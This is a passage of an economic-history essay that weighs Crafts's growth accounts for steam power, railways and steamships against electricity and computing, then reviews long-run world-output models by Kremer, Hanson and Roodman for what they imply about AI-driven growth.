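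The example's estimate is generous because it applies the whole price cut to the amount of power people used after the price fell. The same cut would have saved only £6.5 million on the 1.668 million horsepower in use in 1870.

| Stationary engines | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in horsepower per worker, % a year | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
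| Engines' share of national income, % | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Contribution of capital deepening, points | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Contribution of TFP, points | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Horsepower per worker grew at about 4 or 5 per cent a year throughout. Steam's contribution to growth rose mainly because engines gradually became a larger part of the economy.

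The least reliable figure is for TFP between 1800 and 1830. A horsepower cost a Manchester mill £20.4 a year in both years, while prices in general fell, which would imply that steam became less productive. Crafts thought this unlikely. In his 2003 working paper of the same title he assumed no change, and in the published article he counted only the known improvements in Cornwall. Even if steam had improved as fast before 1830 as it did afterwards, its extra contribution to growth would have been less than 0.02 points.

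### Railways and steamships

Crafts calculated the contribution of railways separately. Early railways depended entirely on steam, so he credited steam with the whole network, track as well as locomotives. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 its railway capital was worth 30 per cent of GDP.

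From 1830 to 1850 almost all of the railways' contribution came from building them. Capital deepening added 0.14 points a year and TFP only 0.02. Over the next twenty years TFP added 0.14 points a year, as companies ran more trains and improved their engines, track and signals. After 1870 railway capital per worker hardly grew, and the railways' total contribution fell to 0.07 points a year.

The working paper covered only stationary engines and railways. For the published version, Crafts added steamships, which raised the total for 1850–70 from 0.38 to 0.41 points and the total for 1870–1910 from 0.21 to 0.31.

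| Points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total | Total from TFP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

From 1830 to 1870, steam contributed to Britain's growth mostly through railways. Comparing AI only with factory steam engines therefore leaves out most of steam's effect on growth in those decades.

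### Steam's share of total growth

Crafts put growth in British output per worker at 0.4 per cent a year from 1780 to 1831, 1.2 per cent from 1831 to 1873, and 0.9 per cent from 1873 to 1913. The steam accounts use slightly different periods, but they are close enough for a rough comparison. Steam contributed about a twentieth of this growth up to 1830, a quarter from 1830 to 1870, and a third from 1870 to 1910.

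Steam's contributions, compounded over the whole 150 years, would have raised output per worker by about 29 per cent by 1910. But output per worker almost tripled between 1780 and 1913.

In the two decades before 1850, steam added 0.2 percentage points a year to Britain's growth, about a fifth of the historical benchmark of one percentage point. Even at its peak, it added only about 0.4 points a year.

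Steam mattered more within industry, which used nearly all the stationary engines. Crafts estimates that the growing number of engines per worker added 0.09 percentage points to annual industrial productivity growth in 1800–30, 0.18 in 1830–70 and 0.39 in 1870–1910. In the last period, industrial output per worker grew by only about 0.8 per cent a year, so engines provided about half of its growth.

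These figures also count against an old explanation of Britain's late-Victorian slowdown, that the gains from steam had run out and those from electricity had yet to arrive. Steam's contribution to the whole economy fell by only 0.1 points after 1870, and its contribution to industry was still rising. *Sooner than you think* (Crafts and Mills, 2023) found a serious slowdown in labour productivity growth in the 1870s, but also rejected the end of the steam age as its cause.

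### Why the contribution came so late

In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, Britain had only about 160,000 steam horsepower. Steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of its capital stock, and water wheels still supplied as much power. The figures below come from John Kanefsky's 1979 study of British industry, which Crafts considers broadly accurate despite gaps in the records from 1800 to 1838 and after 1870.

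| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Wind horsepower | Steam's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

(The 1870 figure for steam includes some engines that were not in use, which is why the growth accounts start from 1.668 million.)

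A technology that makes up a small share of the economy can't add much to growth, even if it improves quickly. In his later work on wages, Crafts gave steam engines a weight of 1.7 per cent in the growth accounts for 1830. At that weight, engines would have needed to become 10 per cent more productive every year to add even 0.17 percentage points to annual growth.

Steam spread slowly mainly because early engines burned so much coal. A Newcomen engine used about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine cut this to 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century to 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century to 2.

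The published article gives these figures in pounds per hour, which is the correct unit. The working paper gives them in pounds per year, which is physically impossible because two pounds of coal contain only enough energy to supply one horsepower for about ten hours, even if no heat is wasted.

Watt's engines worked at low pressure. Steam at higher pressure can expand further in the cylinder and do more work for each pound of coal, but it needs a stronger boiler. Engineers in Cornwall developed high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive at the local tin mines, which were far from the coalfields. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year.

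Cotton manufacturers in Lancashire did not adopt the Cornish high-pressure engine because their coal was cheap, they needed very reliable power, and the engine had higher fixed costs. High-pressure steam began to pay in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Engineers worked harder on using high pressure after 1850, when advances in the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel. The yearly cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire mill, before adjusting for inflation, fell from £20.4 in 1830 to £13.4 in 1850 and £8.0 in 1870.

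At sea, the fuel problem was worse because a ship had to carry its own coal. The longer the voyage, the more coal it needed and the less room it had for cargo. A steamship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but such ships burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. By 1870 steamships burned about a quarter of that and could sail profitably up to around 3,500 miles. In the 1890s they could sail profitably from Britain to California and East Asia, partly because cheap steel made their hulls lighter.

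Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. Farming and services other than transport used hardly any.

### Mills that stayed with water

Crafts attributes the delay mostly to the cost of early steam power. Records of individual American mills show that many owners kept their water wheels even after steam became cheaper. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies how steam spread among these mills. An earlier presentation of this work, *Technological Stickiness* (2024), puts the time to peak adoption at 100 years.

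"Gaining Steam" uses digitised handwritten returns from the Census of Manufactures for 1850 to 1880 to study American lumber and flour mills, which were early users of mechanical power. It compares counties with different amounts of potential water power, because cheaper steam should help a county with few good rivers more than one with many. As steam became cheaper, milling did grow faster in the counties with less water power.

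Most of this growth came from new mills. Few existing water mills switched to steam, mainly because of sunk costs, which an owner has already paid and cannot recover. Suppose water power costs 15 dollars a year per horsepower, including 10 for the dam and wheel, and steam costs 13. Someone building a new mill should choose steam. An owner who already has a dam and wheel pays only the other 5 dollars by staying with water, so keeps the wheel. *Gaining Steam*, a summary from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that switching could also involve refitting the mill.

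The problem persisted even as old mills closed and new ones opened. A steam engine had high fixed costs, so many small new mills started with water power. If they later grew large enough for steam to be worthwhile, their owners had already paid for a dam and wheel, and so had less reason to switch. The 2024 version of *Gaining Steam* estimates a model of these decisions and concludes that the resulting delay in adopting steam was large and wasteful for society.

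The study's results may not carry over fully to Britain, which had cheaper coal in its industrial districts and switched to steam earlier. In the United States, steam overtook water in total horsepower only in the 1860s. The comparison between counties shows where milling grew fastest, but not how much steam raised national output, since mills in one county may have grown partly by taking business from mills in another. Still, the study suggests that established businesses don't always adopt a new technology when its price falls.

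### What the growth accounts leave out

Crafts's method measures how much growth came through steam, but not how much slower growth would have been without steam, which depends on what people would have done instead. Fogel argued that investors would have put their money into other projects and earned a normal return, so only the total factor productivity (TFP) part should count. On that view, steam's contribution never exceeded 0.21 percentage points a year.

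Crafts treats the full figure as an upper limit, because it rests on the assumption that none of the capital in engines and railways would have existed without steam. He expects many economists to choose a figure in between. If Britain had put its railway money into other projects, the return on them would probably have fallen.

Even the full figure could be too low for the later years. Crafts compares new steam engines with older ones, not with a Britain without steam. In 1830 water could have replaced much of the steam power in use, at some extra cost. By 1907 steam engines supplied 54 times as much power as water wheels, and Britain did not have enough rivers to make up the difference. His accounts also don't credit steam with its part in the falling importance of land.

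A more familiar objection is that steam had spillovers, which would appear in the equation as TFP growth in the rest of the economy. Crafts did not estimate these gains, but he thinks they were negligible before 1850. Railways did little to change where industry was located, because Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. Von Tunzelmann found that inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textiles for other kinds of power.

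Spillovers were probably larger after 1850. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argue this of the Corliss engine, an American design that a British business first installed in 1861. Its improved valves saved fuel and kept the flow of power steady. In their view, it helped manufacturers build larger factories and gather in cities, where they benefited from being close to one another. Steamships may also have had spillovers, by cutting the cost of trade and allowing countries to specialise.

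Crafts replies that adding these gains would strengthen his main result, since they came in the second half of the century, when steam's measured contribution was already greatest. This defends his dates well, but it is a weaker defence of his claim that steam never dominated growth. He estimates that total TFP grew by 0.75 per cent a year in 1831–73, of which steam's measured TFP explains about 0.12 points. Nobody has shown that spillovers from steam made up half of the remaining TFP growth, but if they did, steam's total contribution for those decades would double to about 0.6 points, or half of all growth in output per worker.

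Estimates of steam's contribution before 1831 have much less room for error, because TFP growth in the whole economy was only about 0.3 per cent a year, and much of that came from industries whose new machines did not need steam. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, note that counting spillovers would move TFP growth from one industry to another without raising the total.

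The accounts may also miss improvements in quality. Horsepower measures how much power an engine supplies, but not how steadily or reliably. A spinning mill would have paid more for an engine that ran smoothly, because uneven motion breaks thread. Crafts's figures reflect part of the improvement, since after the middle of the century officials recorded the power engines actually produced as well as their nominal rating. But he had no quality-adjusted prices like those statisticians now use for computers.

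### What else raised growth

In his earlier accounts, Crafts estimated how much growth came from new technology in six industries that changed greatly during the Industrial Revolution: cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways. Output per worker grew by 0.78 per cent a year between 1780 and 1860, and these industries contributed 0.46 percentage points of that. Steam contributed an average of about 0.11 points a year over the same period. Most of what the six industries added therefore came from other improvements, such as spinning machines and puddling, a new way of refining iron.

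Newer GDP figures lower total growth in output per worker over the period to about 0.6 per cent a year, but the ranking is much the same. Crafts and Woltjer report that the modernised industries produced 29 per cent of the economy's value added but accounted for 65 per cent of its TFP growth. Cotton alone contributed about a quarter of TFP growth.

Output per worker grew almost half a percentage point a year faster after 1780 than in the previous eighty years, and the modernised industries contributed about that much. In the 2004 version of his paper, Crafts concluded that new technology could explain the whole acceleration even though steam explained little of it.

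New machines alone would not explain why growth continued, because people had invented useful things for centuries and each time the gains had tailed off. Mokyr (2020) argues that technology progressed plenty before 1750, but never enough to raise the very low rate of growth much. He adopts the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's idea that the change was in the method of invention. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, also sees this change as the essence of the Industrial Revolution.

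The new method was partly a habit of testing what worked and recording the results so that others could build on them. Crafts describes the science as primitive, but it let people keep improving an invention after the breakthrough. For example, engineers cut the coal needed per horsepower by more than 90% between Newcomen's steam engines and those of the early twentieth century, and much of the saving came long after Watt.

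Patents show a similar pattern. Alessandro Nuvolari and Valentina Tartari ranked English patents from 1702 to 1841 by a measure like citation counts. Half of the top 0.5 per cent dated from 1794 or earlier, but half of all patents came after 1823. A few outstanding inventions were followed by many more lesser ones, and TFP growth picked up after 1830.

This timing fits Crafts's explanation but does not prove it. The number of patents could also have risen because the economy was larger or because inventors had more reason to patent their ideas. Growth accounting cannot test his explanation, because the equation has no separate term for a better way of inventing, which would raise TFP in any industry that used the resulting inventions.

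## What electricity and computers did to growth

Britain industrialised only once, so its history alone can't show whether a technology like steam usually causes a break in the growth trend. Electricity and computing provide two more cases. Economists put both in the same class as steam, and both had their greatest early effect in the United States, the frontier economy of the twentieth century.

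### Three technologies compared

Crafts took his equation for steam from a study of American computing, so the results are fairly easy to compare. In the 2003 version of his steam paper, Crafts reports that computing, including software and telecommunications equipment, added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in American labour productivity between 1974 and 1990. Steam's contribution peaked at about 0.4 points. Of computing's 0.68 points, 0.41 came from businesses' growing stock of computing equipment and 0.27 from the industry's growing efficiency in making it.

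Crafts and Woltjer later published revised figures for all three technologies. The last column below counts the years from Watt's patent in 1769, Thomas Edison's first New York power station in 1882 and the microchip in 1959.

| Technology | Period | Contribution, points a year | Years since the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 | up to 61 |
| | 1830–70 | 0.30 | 61–101 |
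| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 101–141 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1919 | 0.10 | 17–37 |
| | 1919–29 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers | 37–47 |
| | 1929–41 | 0.20 | 47–59 |
| Computing, US | 1974–95 | 0.77 | 15–36 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 36–45 |
| | 2004–12 | 0.64 | 45–53 |

Crafts puts the delay before the main effect on growth at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Eighty years after Watt's patent is about 1850, when steam's two strongest decades began. Computing's largest contribution also came about 40 years after the microchip, and about 50 years after the first electronic computers, though computing is usually described as much faster than steam or electricity. It did contribute more before its peak than they did before theirs.

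The price of computers fell by 22 per cent a year between 1974 and 1995, fast enough to halve in less than three years. The real cost of steam power never fell by more than about 3.5 per cent a year, so it took at least twenty years to halve.

Part of computing's lead over steam comes from better price statistics. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a computer that is twice as fast for the same money counts as a price cut. Crafts could not make this adjustment for steam. He estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.1 percentage points a year to computing's contribution through capital deepening and about the same through total factor productivity. Without it, computing would have contributed about 0.5 points a year in 1974–90, only slightly more than steam did in its best two decades.

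The figures for electricity are the least certain. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) put its contribution in the 1920s at 0.98 percentage points a year, against 0.37 in the later table. Most of the gap comes from spillovers. The earlier estimate relied on a finding that TFP growth had sped up most in the industries that adopted electric motors fastest, which implied that motors added 2.4 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing, or about 0.7 points in the whole economy. The later table includes only about 0.2 points for spillovers. Depending on which estimate is right, electricity in the 1920s contributed either more than computing did before 1995 or half as much.

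### Why the gains came late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, whose work underlies modern growth accounting, remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew 3.3 per cent a year from 1960 to 1973 but only 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1989, while computers were spreading through offices. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

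Crafts thinks the real paradox is that anyone expected computers to add more to growth. Income from computing equipment was only 3.3 per cent of national income in 1974–90, and steam had contributed little while its share was small. Computers added 0.68 points to labour productivity growth in those years, which was a lot by historical standards and half of the total, so their effect did show up in the statistics. Growth looked poor because everything else together added only about 0.7 points.

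Paul David gave a different explanation in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared computers with electric motors. In 1899 motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Even then, simply replacing a steam engine with a motor did not save much.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft running through the building. Belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the shaft, whatever their place in the production process. Many of the first factories to electrify kept this layout and used one big electric motor to turn the old shaft.

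The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own small motor. Managers could then place machines in the order workers used them. Materials moved more easily, and without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a lighter, single-story building. But these savings often required a new factory, and owners had good reason to wait while the old one was still usable, much as American millers had kept their water wheels.

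Total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing rose from 0.5 per cent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 per cent in 1919–29. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this largely to the new kind of electrified factory. They also credit new limits on immigration, which made labour scarcer and gave employers more reason to save it.

Reorganisation can also distort productivity statistics. A business that adopts a new technology has to retrain people and redesign their jobs. This is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later, but national accounts mostly leave it out. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, in a paper of that name.

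Suppose an economy's workers and equipment can produce 100 units a year. For five years, firms divert some of them to reorganisation, which reduces output by 4 units a year. By the end, firms have given up 20 units to build know-how that earns an ordinary return of 10 per cent, or 2 units a year.

| Units a year | Before | During the five years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 96 | 102 |
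| Unmeasured investment | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 102 |
| Change in measured productivity | – | −4% | +6.3% |

True TFP never changes in this example, since the 2 extra units are only the return on an investment, but the official figures show a slump and then a boom. Any real improvement from the technology would be additional. Growth figures are distorted only while unmeasured investment is growing faster or slower than the rest of the economy, so the problem is worst when a technology is new.

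Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that counting unmeasured investment connected with computers would make American TFP in 2017 about 16 per cent higher than the official figure. If that gap had built up over forty years, it would have added a little under 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. But the J-curve is hard to use as evidence while a technology is still spreading, because a technology that was going to disappoint would also produce heavy spending and weak productivity at first.

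Crafts expected AI to take less time to affect growth than steam or electricity did. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he reasoned that countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets, and that machine-learning systems are designed to improve over time. Firms would still need to reorganise work to use AI.

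### The surge of the late 1990s

American labour productivity growth finally picked up in the mid-1990s, from 1.54 per cent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 per cent in 1996–2001. On the figures Crafts used in 2003, computing's contribution rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, slightly more than the whole acceleration. About three-fifths of the increase in computing's contribution came from businesses installing more equipment, and the rest came from total factor productivity growth in the computer industry itself.

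At first the gains seemed to have spread much further. In 2001 Crafts cited figures in which TFP growth outside the production of computing equipment had risen from 0.51 per cent a year in 1974–95 to 1.13 per cent in 1996–2000. Many economists took this as a sign that firms had at last learned to use their computers, as factories had with motors in the 1920s. Two years later he used revised figures that included the recession year of 2001. In these, the contribution of TFP growth outside computing equipment was only 0.47 percentage points for 1996–2001, lower than in the early 1990s. Studies of individual firms found gains from reorganisation, so some of it probably paid off, but the national evidence was much weaker than it had looked.

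The surge lasted about nine years. From 2004 to 2012 computing contributed 0.64 points a year, less than it had before 1995. Compared with the rate of 1974–95, the boom had added about 0.7 points a year and left labour productivity nearly 7 per cent higher. This was a valuable gain, but it raised the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. Businesses kept using computers after 2004, but their equipment no longer grew and improved as quickly as it had in the 1990s.

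### A trend that did not rise

GDP per person in the United States has grown at close to 2 per cent a year since the 1870s. Electricity cannot have started this trend, because Edison's power station opened only in 1882 and electricity added just 0.1 percentage points a year to growth before 1919. Computing did not raise the trend either.

This could mean that neither technology added to long-run growth, or that growth would have fallen without them, as the gains from older technologies ran out. The two explanations fit the GDP figures equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

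Productivity growth varied widely despite the steady trend. American TFP growth rose from 0.9 per cent a year in 1899–1909 to 2.2 per cent in 1960–73, then dropped to 0.5 per cent in 1973–89. Crafts and Woltjer report that the industries producing computing equipment supplied 0.43 of the 0.79 percentage points of yearly TFP growth between 1974 and 2012, and everything else supplied 0.36. On these figures, computing seems to have kept a bad slowdown from being worse.

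Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, describe a model in which a new technology can sustain growth without raising it. In their simulated economy, researchers discover general-purpose technologies at unpredictable times and other people develop uses for them. If the modellers stop new ones from arriving, the existing ones improve by less and less, and growth eventually stops. It recovers when new ones arrive again. Several technologies are usually at different stages at once, so their effects tend to cancel out and an important new one often causes no visible surge. The model does not show that electricity or computing sustained growth in this way, because the modellers assumed that each technology would run into diminishing returns.

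The growth accounts can't settle the matter either because, as with steam, they don't show what people would have done without computers. If computing drew money and talented engineers away from other industries, it may have caused some of the weakness in those industries that it seemed to make up for.

The case for electricity is weaker still. American TFP grew at 1.9 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, and electricity's measured contribution was 0.16 percentage points. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and entertainment and communications together accounted for only 38 per cent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. Computing therefore seems likely to have helped sustain growth after 1973, but it is much less likely that the century's growth depended on any one technology.

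The growth trend did not rise a second time. It stayed flat in the century of computing, even though computing added more to yearly growth than steam ever did. This is hard to explain if the power of a single technology decides whether the trend rises. It is easier if, as Crafts and Mokyr argue, the lasting change in Britain was a better way of inventing.

AI might also improve the way people invent. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it led to many further inventions and the microscope because it improved research. If AI is like the microscope, we can learn little about it from the record of electric motors. But scientists have used computers to run calculations and analyse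 data for decades, and that did not raise the growth trend. To raise it, AI would have to improve research much more than earlier computers did.

### Is the category any use for forecasting?

Some economic historians doubt that steam, electricity and computing belong in the same category. Alexander Field's 2008 paper *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* questions whether the field needs the concept of general-purpose technologies (GPTs). In his 2011 book *A Great Leap Forward*, he points out that the cotton gin arguably had large effects on productivity despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has had hardly any despite its many uses. He also compared eleven published lists of GPTs and found that only steam, electricity and computing were on all of them.

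Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, tested the theory on electricity, which almost everyone accepts as a general purpose technology. They collected figures on electricity use per factory worker in five countries before the Second World War to see whether manufacturing productivity grew faster as electricity spread.

| Country | Manufacturing productivity between the wars |
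|---|---|
| United States | Very fast growth in the 1920s, with a milder rise in the trend |
| Britain | Faster growth throughout |
| Japan | Some acceleration, with uncertain timing |
| France | Fast growth in the 1920s, stagnation in the 1930s |
| Germany | No statistically significant change |

Britain, France and Germany adopted electricity at a similar pace but had very different results. British productivity growth roughly doubled from its pre-1913 rate, even though British workers used only about a third as much electricity as Americans. Ristuccia and Solomou found a correlation of 0.22 between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Growth in electricity use therefore explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in productivity growth.

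This is good evidence that electricity did not raise productivity automatically. It is weaker evidence against David's explanation, because a factory's electricity use does not show whether its owner had rearranged the machines. Five years during a depression is also a short time for the benefits to appear. In Germany, growth did rise, from 2.1 to 2.8 per cent a year, but output varied so much between the wars that the difference could be chance.

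Bekar and colleagues reply that critics have tested a prediction that only the early models made. They define a general-purpose technology by its technical features, such as having many uses and no close substitutes, rather than by its effect on GDP. The felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify because other pens can replace it. Lasers do, even though businesses could use them without changing much else and so avoided great disruption.

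That defence of the concept is reasonable, but it makes the class even less useful for forecasting, since a technology in it may or may not cause a surge. Comparing steam, electricity and computers is more informative than the label, though three cases are very few.

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, think economists were too quick to call AI a general purpose technology. They prefer to call it a large technical system, which is what historians of technology call things like power grids, whose many parts have to work together. If they are right, the closest parallel from the age of steam may be the railways, whose contribution to growth fell sharply once most of the network had been built.

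## Statistical fits to thousands of years of world output

Steam, electricity and computing are only three cases, all from the last 250 years. Some researchers have looked instead for a pattern in the growth of the whole human economy since the Stone Age. If growth has been speeding up for thousands of years, the Industrial Revolution was a recent part of a long trend, and another acceleration would be less surprising.

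Most of this work uses world population or total world output rather than output per person. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so total output grew mainly because the population grew. The historical benchmark of one percentage point, however, refers to income per person.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the best-known explanation for a long acceleration. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. Better technology feeds more people, who invent still more.

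In Kremer's simplest model, the amount of land is fixed, and output Y depends on technology A and population P:

Y = A × P^α

As Malthus assumed, population grows until income per person is back at a fixed level. Population growth must then be proportional to technological progress, which depends on the number of people:

growth rate of P = growth rate of A ÷ (1 − α)

growth rate of A = g × P

Here g is how inventive each person is. The two lines together imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to 1 million BC and found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year.

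| Year | Population, millions | Actual growth to the next date, % a year | Growth at 0.52 points per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02 | 1.58 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81 | 2.33 |

The fit is good for such a simple rule, except in the last row. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more land, and so more people to begin with, developed technology faster. This test covers few societies, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the world population curve.

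Steam has no special role in this account. With 900 million people in the world by 1800, somebody was going to invent something important.

### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

At a constant growth rate, every doubling takes as long as the last. Now suppose that the growth rate itself doubles whenever the economy doubles. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500, the third 250, and so on:

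1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … = 2,000 years

The economy doubles infinitely many times before the 2,000 years are up, so its size passes any limit you care to name.

A weaker effect has the same result. Suppose that

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, Y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when Y becomes infinite. The time remaining is

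1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

If B is 0.5 and growth is 1 per cent a year, that is 200 years, which agrees with the fit in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of world population. They announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's coefficient, applied to the 1960 population of three billion, would have put the date in 2023. The growth rate of world population instead peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved.

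The predicted date also depends on which centuries of data people use. In the AI Impacts analysis, growth between AD 1 and 500 implied a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implied about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implied the late twentieth century.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to estimates of world output since 2 million BC. In the simplest version, output is a sum of parts that each double at their own fixed pace:

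Y = a × 2^(t ÷ T₁) + b × 2^(t ÷ T₂) + c × 2^(t ÷ T₃)

T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the doubling times, t is the year, and a, b and c set the starting sizes. A fast-growing part can be too small to notice for thousands of years and then outgrow everything else. Hanson preferred a version that also lets one mode take over from another suddenly or gradually.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | When it becomes dominant |
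|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | 2020 |

World output grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson also counted an earlier jump of about 150-fold, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of hunting populations. If the next jump were similar, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson estimated that this next mode would begin between 2067 and 2120 if each mode lasts for a similar number of its own doublings. If instead total output grows by a similar factor in each mode, the two earlier economic modes imply dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he wrote.

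Three jumps are a small sample, and one of them is not economic. In another version of the abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

Hanson's preferred version has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. The equation gives growth of about 5.7 per cent a year in 2020, when industry becomes dominant, rising later to 11.6 per cent. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 per cent a year. Hanson ran a similar check by fitting his models only to data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold growth and the preferred version only 22-fold.

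### Roodman's fit

The most careful statistical work is by David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In a technical paper on how growth changes over the very long run, Roodman (2020) used estimates of world output that rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

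The constant δ allows for a small steady loss, such as forgotten knowledge. The shocks allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and each shock affects everything that follows. Roodman could therefore simulate alternative histories from the same starting point. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000.

Roodman estimated B, the exponent relating the growth rate to the size of the world economy, at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. In half of the simulations starting from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the same work, gives a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side of that date. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of his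 colleagues, the model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

Roodman's explanation of the acceleration resembles Kremer's, but includes capital and skills as well as people. In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit of each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can reinvest four times as much, so each input grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, to 36. If technology had never improved, output would have doubled each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4.

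Roodman expects output to stay finite, however large it gets, because new ideas take time to spread and growth therefore happens in steps. Natural resources could also run out. When he added them to a simulation, explosive growth used them up and output collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that if growth explodes again, AI is the most plausible cause.

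Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of Roodman's simulated histories, except during the Industrial Revolution. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier data points to the fit. Since 1990, output has been surprisingly low. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a "very crude" plot on which the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend. Roodman's test deserves more weight because it measures how far each observation is from a prediction based on earlier data.

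The recent shortfall in growth delays the projected date by about two decades. On a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, world output would already have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Putting the actual rate of 3.7 per cent into the formula for the time remaining gives about 50 years, or 2069. Even that date assumes growth starts rising again immediately.

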